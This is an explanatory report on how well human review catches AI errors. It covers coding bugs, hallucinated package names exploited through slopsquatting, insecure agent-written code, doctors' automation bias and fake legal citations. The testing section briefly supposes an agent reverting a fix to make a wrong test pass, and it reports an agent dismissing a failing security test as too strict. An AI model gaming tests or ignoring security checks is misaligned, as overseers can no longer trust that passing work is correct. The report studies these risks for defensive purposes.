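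The claim that such people don't know they are out of their depth has much weaker support. If they usually sense it, some will ask a colleague or look for an outside check, which raises the checking rate. But their doubt could also lower the rate, because someone who doubts her own answer may trust the AI's more readily. McIntosh's study did not test this, since its participants had no machine to defer to.

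Both sides accept one exception, which is that people can be confidently wrong when they follow a mistaken rule. In Dunning's example, £100 invested at 5% a year for 20 years grows to £265 with compound interest, but people who assume straight-line growth answer £200 and feel sure of it. They would approve an AI-written savings calculator that made the same mistake, and might introduce the mistake into a correct one. The card puzzles may be similar, since most people who fail them pick the cards named in the rule. That would help explain why the lowest scorers were so confident.

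Dunning also mentions a result that limits the reply about judging by effects. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, and only three of those realised they had failed. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 realised it, but more than half still couldn't tell that what they had done was wrong.

The Dunning-Kruger research offers almost no support for the view that even skilled review is weak. The high scorers in these experiments judged answers fairly well, and Kruger and Dunning's trained students judged them very well. That view has to rest on the illusion of explanatory depth, automation bias and direct counts of what experts miss.

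### Where the three views part

The view that inspection makes hallucination a minor problem differs from the two views that doubt inspection on five points of fact. The table shows what must be true on each point for each view to hold. Few of the writers above have taken a position on all five.

| Disputed point | Inspection makes it minor | Even skilled review is weak | It depends on the user's skill |
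|---|---|---|---|
| What running the output reveals | Most errors that matter, if the user tests well | Mainly the least dangerous errors | Only failures that the user can recognise |
| What experts catch | Most of what remains | Too little, because faulty output looks sound | Most of what remains |
| Whether experts check | Yes, where the stakes justify it | Less and less, as good output piles up | Often enough for their skill to count |
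| What non-experts catch | Whatever a test or a lookup exposes | Even less than experts | Few silent errors |
| Whether aids close the gap | Largely, through tests and agents that run code | Not without new false confidence | Only if they supply the missing knowledge |

If experts found nine in ten silent errors and non-experts found two in ten, the claim that skilled review is weak would be wrong about detection, and its defenders would have to show that experts don't check. If both groups found about four in ten, hiring better reviewers would achieve little. If running the output exposed nearly everything harmful, neither detection rate would matter much.

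## Which coding errors show up when the code runs

Running a program exposes an error only if the run reaches the faulty line with data that triggers the error. A call to an invented function stops nearly every run that reaches it, while a gap in access control may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The table sorts coding errors by what usually exposes them.

| What exposes the error | Example | What the user sees |
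|---|---|---|
| The compiler or interpreter, which translates or executes the code | An invented method or a missing bracket | An error message, usually at once |
| A test | A shop charges for delivery on an order that just qualifies for free delivery | A failed test, if someone wrote one for that case |
| Use with real data | A program can't read a date in an unfamiliar format | A crash or a wrong result, perhaps weeks later |
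| An attacker | Any customer can open any other customer's invoice | Nothing, until someone abuses it |
| Nothing for a long time | A yearly report leaves out refunds | A report that looks normal |

Running the code works best for errors in the first row. In this Python example, a model has used a method called `add` to put a name on a list, but Python lists have no such method:

```python
guests = ["Ada", "Grace"]
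guests.add("Edsger")
```

Python stops at the second line with a message that names the missing method (the real one is `append`). But the error appears only when Python reaches that line. If the faulty call is in the part of a shop's software that handles declined cards, the program runs normally until a bank declines a card. A Java compiler would reject a call like this before the program started.

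Whether a coding error shows up can depend as much on the data as on the line of code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function meant to check whether the labels in a table are all lower case or all upper case. GPT-3.5's version works for text labels but crashes if a label is a number.

A boundary error may never cause a crash. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more:

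```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The condition should be `total >= 50`. Tests with orders of $20 and $80 pass, and only an order of exactly $50 reveals the fault.

A missing permission check is harder still to notice:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return render_invoice(number)
```

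This code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them. Every honest customer sees the right invoice, so the page appears to work. A test could expose the flaw, but only if someone thought to have one customer request another's invoice.

### Bugs in generated code

Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of bugs in AI-generated code. The studies appeared between December 2021 and June 2026, and 83% of them reported functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing. Stability bugs, such as poor error handling or code that is hard to maintain, were reported in 59%, and syntax errors, which a compiler or interpreter catches, in 48%. These are percentages of studies, not of bugs, so they don't show that most bugs are functional.

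The review also suggests that as models improve, simple errors become rarer and faulty logic accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors. If so, running the code exposes a shrinking share of errors. But the evidence is limited, because 85% of the studies examined GPT models and only one examined Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. The reviewers warn that the types of bugs reported for each model partly reflect how much attention researchers gave it.

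It isn't clear how many of these bugs are hallucinations. The review's abstract attributes "a substantial proportion" to hallucination, but the main text says that only a small proportion of the studies named it as the cause. The difference seems to come from the definition of hallucination. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) counts code that conflicts with the user's requirements as hallucinated, a definition that would include many ordinary logic errors. Gao and colleagues say the number would be much smaller with a narrow definition.

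### Packages that do not exist

Invented names usually fail harmlessly, but an invented package name can expose the developer to an attack. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package, installation normally fails and the developer finds out. But anyone can register many of the unused names. If an attacker has registered the invented one, installation succeeds and the attacker's code can run on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

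Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent packages in *We Have a Package for You!* They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names and often repeated the same one. Repetition makes the attack practical because an attacker benefits from registering a name only if a model suggests it again.

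In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. He published his results in May and corrected them in November. In the corrected version, between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages each model named did not exist. The lowest rate is almost the same as that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with openly available weights, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had closed among these five.

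Churilov's first version counted some correct code as hallucinated, because Python programs sometimes refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. For example, a program that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML. Fixing this and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Churilov took his method of extracting names from Spracklen and colleagues, so their rates may be somewhat too high as well, which makes it hard to tell whether the best commercial models have improved at all.

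Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. One small Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named.

The rate of invented packages also depends on the request. Churilov found that models invented 2.3 to 3.1% of packages when answering questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and 4.8 to 5.4% when answering AI-written questions. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found a rate near zero for modern coding models on realistic Python tasks. They conclude that the danger lies in rare cases rather than typical use. A developer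 who mostly asks for help with popular libraries may therefore see very few invented packages.

### Who registers the invented names

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of every model in the study, although the registries' rules block some of them. More than half differ from a real package's name by a single character, so a developer could easily mistake them for real packages. Shared names are an exception, since 81% of the invented names in the earlier study were each invented by only one model.

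Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, within about six months. His list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, but people registered only one name on it, which is about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication, because it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

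At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and not every registration is an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. But the models also suggested at least 23 package names that had already hosted malware, which the registries removed.

As a rough estimate, if 4% of the packages a model names are invented, and someone registers 1% of invented names within six months, then about 4 in 10,000 package mentions will point to an invented name that someone has registered. The true rate could be higher, since attackers would presumably choose the names that models repeat most often. Most of the registered packages may be harmless, but a single malicious one can do far more damage than thousands of failed installations, especially if a coding agent installs it without asking.

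### What a registry check can catch

A simple defence is to automatically look up every package name before installation and block any that the registry doesn't contain. This requires no skill from the user. It stops invented names that nobody has registered, so the developer wastes less time on failed installations.

Some tools prevent the model from writing nonexistent package names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects when the model is writing an installation command and, at each step, rules out any text that could not lead to a package name on an approved list. In tests on five models, this reduced invented packages in installation commands to zero and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response.

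Less strict methods leave many invented names in place. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which giving one model some real package names to consult lowered its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 12.2%. Asking another model to check its own answers lowered the rate only from 26.3% to 25.5%. In the study of eight mostly weaker models, supplying real names cut the rate more, from 24.7% to 11.5%.

None of these checks can catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, because the registry then contains it. "Now that package is on the master list," Spracklen told Communications of the ACM. An approved list that simply copies the registry has the same problem once someone updates it.

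Hillah and colleagues therefore also look at a package's age, its number of releases, and whether it lists an author. In their test, these signals raised ten warnings about two packages that an ordinary registry check had accepted. The system estimated the probability of a problem at only about 30%. The researchers did not establish that either package was malicious, and a legitimate new project could trigger the same warnings.

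A company can go further and allow only vetted packages. This would block a new malicious package, but developers would have to wait for approval whenever they needed a package that wasn't on the list. They could also still choose a vetted package that is wrong for the job.

### Security flaws in code that works

Vulnerable code often does everything the user asked for, so running it doesn't reveal the flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents produce such code. It turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, in which an agent wrote a function, one or more whole files, or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

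The six agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 16.4 to 25.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced working, secure code most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests in 89.1% of tasks and both the functional and security tests in 24.7%, so more than seven in ten of its working programs were vulnerable.

The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is usually a check right next to the risky operation. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts in this category were both working and secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control, which includes missing permission checks, and below 1% for flaws that expose private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents add memory-safety defences as part of writing careful code. To add the other defences, an agent has to work out who should see which data,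 because this isn't in the instructions.

Asking for secure code helps, but many failures remain. Adding one sentence that asked for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro barely changed. The added sentence did little to reduce the exposure of private information.

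We can't use these results to estimate how much everyday generated code is insecure, because every task came from a known vulnerability and the researchers favoured difficult ones. In the smallest tasks, the surrounding code may also have made agents more likely to repeat the original mistake. The study had no human comparison group, and human programmers may well have written many of the original flaws. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the models they tested, but that model ranked in the middle.

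Other estimates vary widely depending on which code is examined and how flaws are detected. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and classified an average of 55.8% of the outputs as vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower rate, 12.1%, from a study of 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that their authors had credited to AI. Its summary of the study doesn't make clear whether the rate covers all the files or only those in Python. The lower rate may be closer to everyday use, but it includes only detectable weaknesses. An automated scan would probably miss the invoice flaw, because the code contains no information about who owns which invoice.

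*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists earlier studies that found vulnerabilities in about 25 to 30% of Python and JavaScript snippets and at least 62% of C programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the gap between working code and secure code can persist as models improve. Google's newest models, for example, did not narrow it significantly when given one attempt at each task.

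### What agents repair

Coding agents repair errors best when running the code produces a clear message. Gao and colleagues describe RustGen, which returns compiler errors to the model. Its programs compiled more often, but logic errors and missing features could remain until a person reviewed the code. Another system found error-prone parts of a program without running it and asked the model specific questions about them. It reduced attribute errors, the kind an invented method causes, by 66%, but the amount of code that ran rose by only 13%.

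Those systems used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and today's agents are much more capable. Five of the six agents in the study by Wu and colleagues produced working code in about nine out of ten tasks. But an agent can repair only the failures it detects. If the tests for the delivery function cover only orders of $20 and $80, no test fails, and nothing prompts the agent to change the function.

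More tests don't help if the agent has misunderstood the rule. An agent that thinks free delivery starts above $50 may write this test:

```python
assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
```

The faulty function passes the test. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent might then restore the error to make the test pass. Professional tests can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found incorrect and incomplete tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems that many of the studies relied on.

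Wu and colleagues describe an agent that tested its work thoroughly but still missed a serious flaw. The agent, Kimi K3, had to rebuild a feature for importing data from uploaded files. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt files, and expanded the set to 33. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it didn't guard enough against unsafe contents in the uploaded files. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the files more safely and passed all the tests.

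Even when a test exposes a security problem, the agent may not fix it. Kimi K3 sometimes treated its own test as too strict and left the code unchanged. Taking more steps didn't reliably make the code more secure. Claude Fable 5 produced the most secure code of the six agents in the fewest steps, while three others took about twice as many.

### How far Willison's claim holds

Willison's claim that hallucinations are the least dangerous errors in code is convincing for invented methods. An invented method usually delays a developer or an agent by a few minutes, while a missing permission check can expose every customer's data without anyone noticing. However, none of these studies compares the damage different errors cause, so the ranking is based mainly on how easy each error is to notice.

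Developers have to check for invented packages that an attacker has registered before they install or run the code, because doing either causes the harm. For most other errors, Willison's advice to test the software by hand is sound, but the result depends on what the user thinks to try. For example, a user can find a missing permission check in a minute by logging in as one customer and asking for another's invoice, but won't find it by opening only their own invoices.

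## How often experts catch AI errors when they look

The most direct evidence on how many AI errors experts catch comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and measured how often they reach the right answer anyway. This measure is slightly stricter than the detection rate in the residual-error formula, because a doctor can notice that the AI is wrong and still settle on another wrong answer.

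### Wrong advice planted on purpose

The most alarming figures come from a 2023 experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, and the radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had produced it. In fact, the researchers had only simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

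| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still misrated more than half of the scans.

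Sánchez warns against treating these figures as rates for routine screening. Real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also never rated the scans without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have got right on their own.

Clinicians seem to have done better with automated readings of heart traces. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which they accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary medication.

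Experts can also miss something because the AI missed it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. With the AI, readers also looked at these scans less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it also tested readers without AI, and the results suggest that they would have found many of the missed cancers on their own.

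Doctors defer to human experts as well as to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI for some physicians and to a human expert for others. The advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups.

### Physicians with AI training

Training in the use of AI doesn't prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

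Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The grading included the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

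These averages combine the three altered cases with three unaltered ones. If physicians in the second group did as well on the unaltered cases as the first group did overall, their first choice was right in about 62% of the altered ones. This rough estimate is much better than the radiologists' results. Part of the reason may be that the physicians didn't have to look at the advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by the New England Journal of Medicine. Those who didn't consult it never saw the errors, so the physicians who did see them were probably right less than 62% of the time.

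The trial can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out. It was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, but the results cover 44, and the missing six could have changed the averages somewhat.

### An AI that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use the evidence behind an AI answer, which might help them catch more errors. They built a system called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, passes the most relevant text to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites.

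The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, marked whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers used CORA's own mistakes rather than planting errors, and they didn't tell the physicians that some answers were wrong.

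Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when CORA was wrong:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
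| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. They had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 and kept it in those 31, or 64.6% of the time (their relative self-reliance). When they started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time (their relative AI reliance).

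Chanda and colleagues had no group that used a textbook or search engine instead of CORA, and no group that simply reconsidered its answers. Reconsidering alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. If it had led to many corrections, some should have occurred in the 44 cases where CORA was also wrong, and none did. We can't rule out that a good textbook would have helped as much as CORA.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

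The physicians kept their own right answer much more often when they thought that no source supported CORA's wrong one. They did so in 23 of 25 such cases, compared with 8 of 23 cases in which they thought that at least one source supported the wrong answer.

When CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases where they saw support for it, compared with 17 of 50 where they saw none.

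Chanda and colleagues write in their abstract that citations "created" this asymmetry, which is a stronger claim than the design allows, because the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations to the answers. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure of her own answer might have been more inclined both to read an ambiguous passage as support and to switch. Some questions may also have had wrong options that were unusually plausible, both in the sources and to the physicians. The numbers are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 is 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting, merely related and contradictory sources.

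The physicians had reason to give weight to the sources. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. A physician who trusts supported answers will therefore usually be right, but will have little protection against a wrong answer that comes with a relevant-looking source. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can deal with the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Lawyers face the same difficulty when a brief cites a real case that doesn't support its point.

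### Two pathology studies with less harm

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found lower rates of harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, four weeks apart and in random order. With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per diagnosis fell from 95 to 76 seconds. In 32 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (0.6%), the pathologist was right alone but wrong with the AI.

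This rate is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It gave a wrong prediction in only 120 readings. The pathologists made the right diagnosis in 26 of these (21.7%) and gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93. When the AI erred, the pathologists were right even less often than the physicians who used CORA.

In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right alone but was wrong with the AI. Pathologists got 26 cases right with the AI, and if they had also been right alone in all of them, they kept a right diagnosis in 26 of 38 cases. That puts the rate at 68% at most, hardly better than that of the physicians in the dermatology study.

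Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI that gave its own estimate and marked the cells it had detected. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), a participant who had been right without the AI followed the AI's wrong estimate. The researchers note that an earlier review found rates of 6 to 11% in other medical specialties.

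The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, participants must therefore have given up more than 7% of their right answers, but the published counts don't show how much more. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and someone who first judged an image at 27% might have said 24% two weeks later without any AI. A second unaided round would have shown how often this happens.

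By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, since it moved participants from wrong to right in only 29 cases. However, their average estimate improved from about 14 percentage points off to about 12. Neither figure is enough on its own, because the 25% threshold matters for choosing a DNA test.

Rosbach and colleagues also gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The countdown didn't make harmful changes more frequent (19 of 280 estimates in each condition), but it made the resulting errors larger, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. Participants with more years of experience relied less on the AI, which agrees with the results for radiologists.

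### Why the results differ

The table compares the five studies of wrong advice. The figure for the physicians in Pakistan is the rough estimate given above.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | When the experts answered alone | Experts right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 scans | Never | 20 to 46%, depending on experience |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Never | About 62% |
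| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 decisions | Just before seeing the AI's answer | 34% |
| Guo and colleagues | 120 of 5,264 readings | In a separate round, four weeks apart | 22% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantially wrong on about half the images | Two weeks earlier | Not reported |

Wrong AI advice did more harm in the dermatology study than in the lung study mostly because the AI was wrong more often. It led the dermatology physicians to abandon a right answer in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), and the lung pathologists in 0.2% of readings, a tenfold difference. But when only wrong AI outputs are counted, the rates were 18% and 10%. A hospital that sees few harmful changes may simply have an accurate AI, and would learn little about how its doctors respond when the AI is wrong.

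Answering before seeing the AI's answer may help experts catch errors, because it gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. The physicians who used CORA had to answer first, and they kept about two-thirds of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The radiologists didn't answer first, and the less experienced ones misrated most of the scans with wrong suggestions. However, the studies also differ in the task, the AI and the participants, so this comparison can't show that answering first made the difference. Answering first also didn't protect the dermatology physicians when a source seemed to support the wrong answer.

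The evidence experts can see also matters. Pathologists have the tissue itself, and the participants in the study by Rosbach and colleagues could see which cells the AI had marked. The dermatology physicians had a written question and passages that CORA had selected, so the evidence for checking CORA's answer came from CORA itself. Guo and colleagues found that pathologists caught few errors, even though seeing the tissue should help them catch more. The radiologists also had the scans, but an image helps only if the expert can interpret it correctly.

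One limit on expert review is that specialists and AI often find the same cases hard. In 44 of CORA's 92 errors, and in at least 81 of the 120 wrong predictions about lung tissue, the expert had also been wrong when working alone. A specialist who would have misdiagnosed a case herself is poorly placed to notice that the AI has done so, even if she looks carefully and doesn't defer to it.

For these medical tasks, the evidence therefore suggests that experts do not catch most of the remaining errors. Some evidence also suggests that skill matters, since experience more than doubled the radiologists' success with wrong suggestions. But even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Almost a third of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong.

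### Better results without catching the errors

An expert can do better with an AI than without it and still miss most of its errors. The dermatology study shows how. Suppose the physicians had given up all 48 of the right answers that CORA contradicted. They would still have gained 110 right answers from its correct advice, and their accuracy would have risen from 70.8% to about 78%. In general, the expert benefits from the AI when

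**wrong answers corrected > right answers spoiled**

and an accurate AI can satisfy this condition even if the expert catches none of its errors. A trial that reports only an improvement in accuracy therefore says little about human review as a safeguard.

Several trials have found such improvements. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI support raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

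The Swedish trial also measured cancers found between screenings, which are close to residual errors. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial found no sign that AI support caused more cancers to be missed. This is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Radiologists may look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing, yet miss no more cancers overall because the AI marks others they would have overlooked.

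The results for diagnosis from written cases are mixed. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five complex cases involving tests, treatment and risk. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone.

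Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit most from AI when they can check its output easily. A radiologist can look at a spot that the AI has marked, while a physician who receives a complete diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning to check it. This would fit the difference between easy and hard checks in programming, but no trial has tested the idea directly.

### When review makes the output worse

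In the same data, the AI's own answers were more accurate than the experts' final answers. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. Their review removed 31 of CORA's 92 errors but added 67 new ones, mostly because they stuck to a wrong answer when CORA had the right one. The lung pathologists were wrong in about 8% of readings with AI support, while the AI's predictions were wrong in 2.3%. In the trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

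Accepting the AI's answers without review would have produced fewer errors in all three studies, but these results don't establish that hospitals should stop checking. CORA's questions came mostly from public collections, which the language model may have seen during training. On open-ended questions based on recent case reports, the same model was right only 62.2% of the time with CORA's help, although the two formats aren't directly comparable. The lung study included 99 cases in which the original diagnosis had been uncertain, which probably put the pathologists at a disadvantage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases. A doctor with a real patient has to find out the relevant facts first, and may notice something that nobody entered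 into the system.

A review that removes one fatal mistake and adds two trivial ones could be worthwhile. But these studies show that expert review doesn't automatically improve the AI's answers. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, each disagreement is more likely to be the reviewer's mistake, and a reviewer who can't tell whose mistake it is will reject more good answers than bad ones.

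### Professional developers as reviewers

There is much less evidence on how many errors professional developers catch in AI-generated code. The bug studies reviewed by Gao and colleagues and the security tests by Wu and colleagues examine faults in the code but don't measure how many of those faults human reviewers find. Spinellis gives no such count either, so any precise figure for how many errors a senior engineer catches would be a guess.

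The medical rates can't fill this gap, because the tasks differ in ways that could make developers either better or worse at catching errors. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, while developers can run the code and write tests, which should help them catch errors that appear when the code runs. But the doctors in these studies usually answered one defined question, often by choosing from a short list. A developer reviewing a change has to look for an unknown number of faults of many kinds, and usually hasn't written her own version to compare it with.

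The eye-tracking study may offer the closest parallel to a missing permission check. In both cases, the reviewer has to notice something the AI left out, and nothing on the screen draws attention to it. A radiologist at least knows she is looking for cancer, but a developer checking whether an invoice page works may not be thinking about who else can open it.

An experiment could measure the detection rate directly by giving professional developers a mix of sound and faulty AI-written changes from a project they know, with their usual tools and time. The faults should include boundary errors, missing permission checks and misread requirements as well as invented functions, and the researchers should report a separate rate for each. The developers would have to point to the fault and explain it, because someone who rejects a faulty change for the wrong reason hasn't found the error. The researchers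 would also need to count how much sound code the developers rejected or broke.

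## Whether professionals check when output is plentiful and errors are rare

A reviewer who could recognise every error will still miss the ones in output she doesn't check. Court filings are a good place to see how often professionals check, because citations are easy to look up. If a fictitious case reaches a judge, it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody looked it up.

### Invented citations in court

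In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in the October version, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis of the American entries of October 2025, found a similar split, with 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers.

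Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), a radio report from early April, Charlotin said the rate was still increasing and put the worldwide total at just over 1,200. The database then grew by almost six cases a day until mid-May and by about five a day from mid-May to October. The pace may have levelled off since the spring, but this is a rough guide because Charlotin can add a decision long after the court issued it.

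These numbers are not error rates, because the database leaves out AI-assisted briefs with no false citations, false citations that a lawyer removed before filing, and false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed. The count could have risen from 207 to 361 because lawyers checked less, because more lawyers used AI and checked as often as before, or because more judges looked up citations.

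We can learn little from the count about how often lawyers catch hallucinations before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. Suppose American lawyers used such tools for 50,000 briefs this year (an invented figure), and 17% of the drafts contained a hallucination. That would be 8,500 faulty drafts, compared with 361 entries in the database. The lawyers may have corrected nearly all the others before filing, or thousands of false statements may be sitting unnoticed in court records.

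Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Citations of nonexistent cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A quick search would therefore have exposed more than half of the errors. Misrepresented cases may be more common than the analysis found, since a judge who confirms that a case exists may not read it closely.

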